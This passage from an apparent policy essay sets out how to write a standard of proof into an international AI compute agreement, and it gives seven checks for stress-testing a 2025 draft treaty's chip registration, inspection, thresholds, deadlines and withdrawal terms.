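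Drafters can also write the standard of proof into the agreement. The parties might require the verification system to have an 80% chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ FLOP before it is half finished. Opponents could still call 80% too low, but they would have to argue for another number instead of treating any doubt as decisive. The standard should specify when detection must happen, because the state may already have copied the model by the end of a run.

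Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not end it. No AI agreement of this kind exists to test his argument, so he relies on nuclear history and on reasoning about how states would behave. He also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that believes a lead in AI would be lasting and decisive has little reason to accept even discreet monitoring.

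### Checks for a proposed text

Before anyone signs a proposed duty, its drafter should try to break it on paper. The 2025 draft gives some practice.

1. Apply the first section's test of equal gains, with 50,000 more chips for each party, whether it buys them, makes them, rents them abroad or puts them in a government laboratory. The 2025 draft registers chips where they stand, so if a Chinese company rented a cluster in Malaysia, the chips would appear in Malaysia's return.

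2. Write the name of every reader beside each figure, including governments with special access, and note what those readers must disclose in exchange. If a figure supports no check, delete it, and keep addresses out of any public register.

3. Make the most powerful member the suspect and follow the inspection procedure from the first complaint to the moment inspectors enter the building. If the suspect's own vote can stop them, the duty is voluntary for that member.

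4. Compare the smallest violation that matters with the likely error in the returns, both now and in two years' time. If the threshold has to fall, check who can lower it and how quickly. Under the 2025 draft the head of the technical body could do so at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep the change.

5. Compare the deadlines with what officials can do. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, yet an appendix to the same draft expects the search for the smallest of these to take about two years. An honest government would miss the deadline and look like a cheat.

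6. Read each exemption for the event that ends it. To avoid the weakness of the 1925 exemption, that event should be the rival's declaration of the same kind of holdings, not its signature.

7. Suppose the largest holder leaves. The 2025 draft asks a departing state for 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. A buyer that depends on foreign chips might comply. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so, and the drafter should decide what the remaining members would still owe each other if one of them refused.
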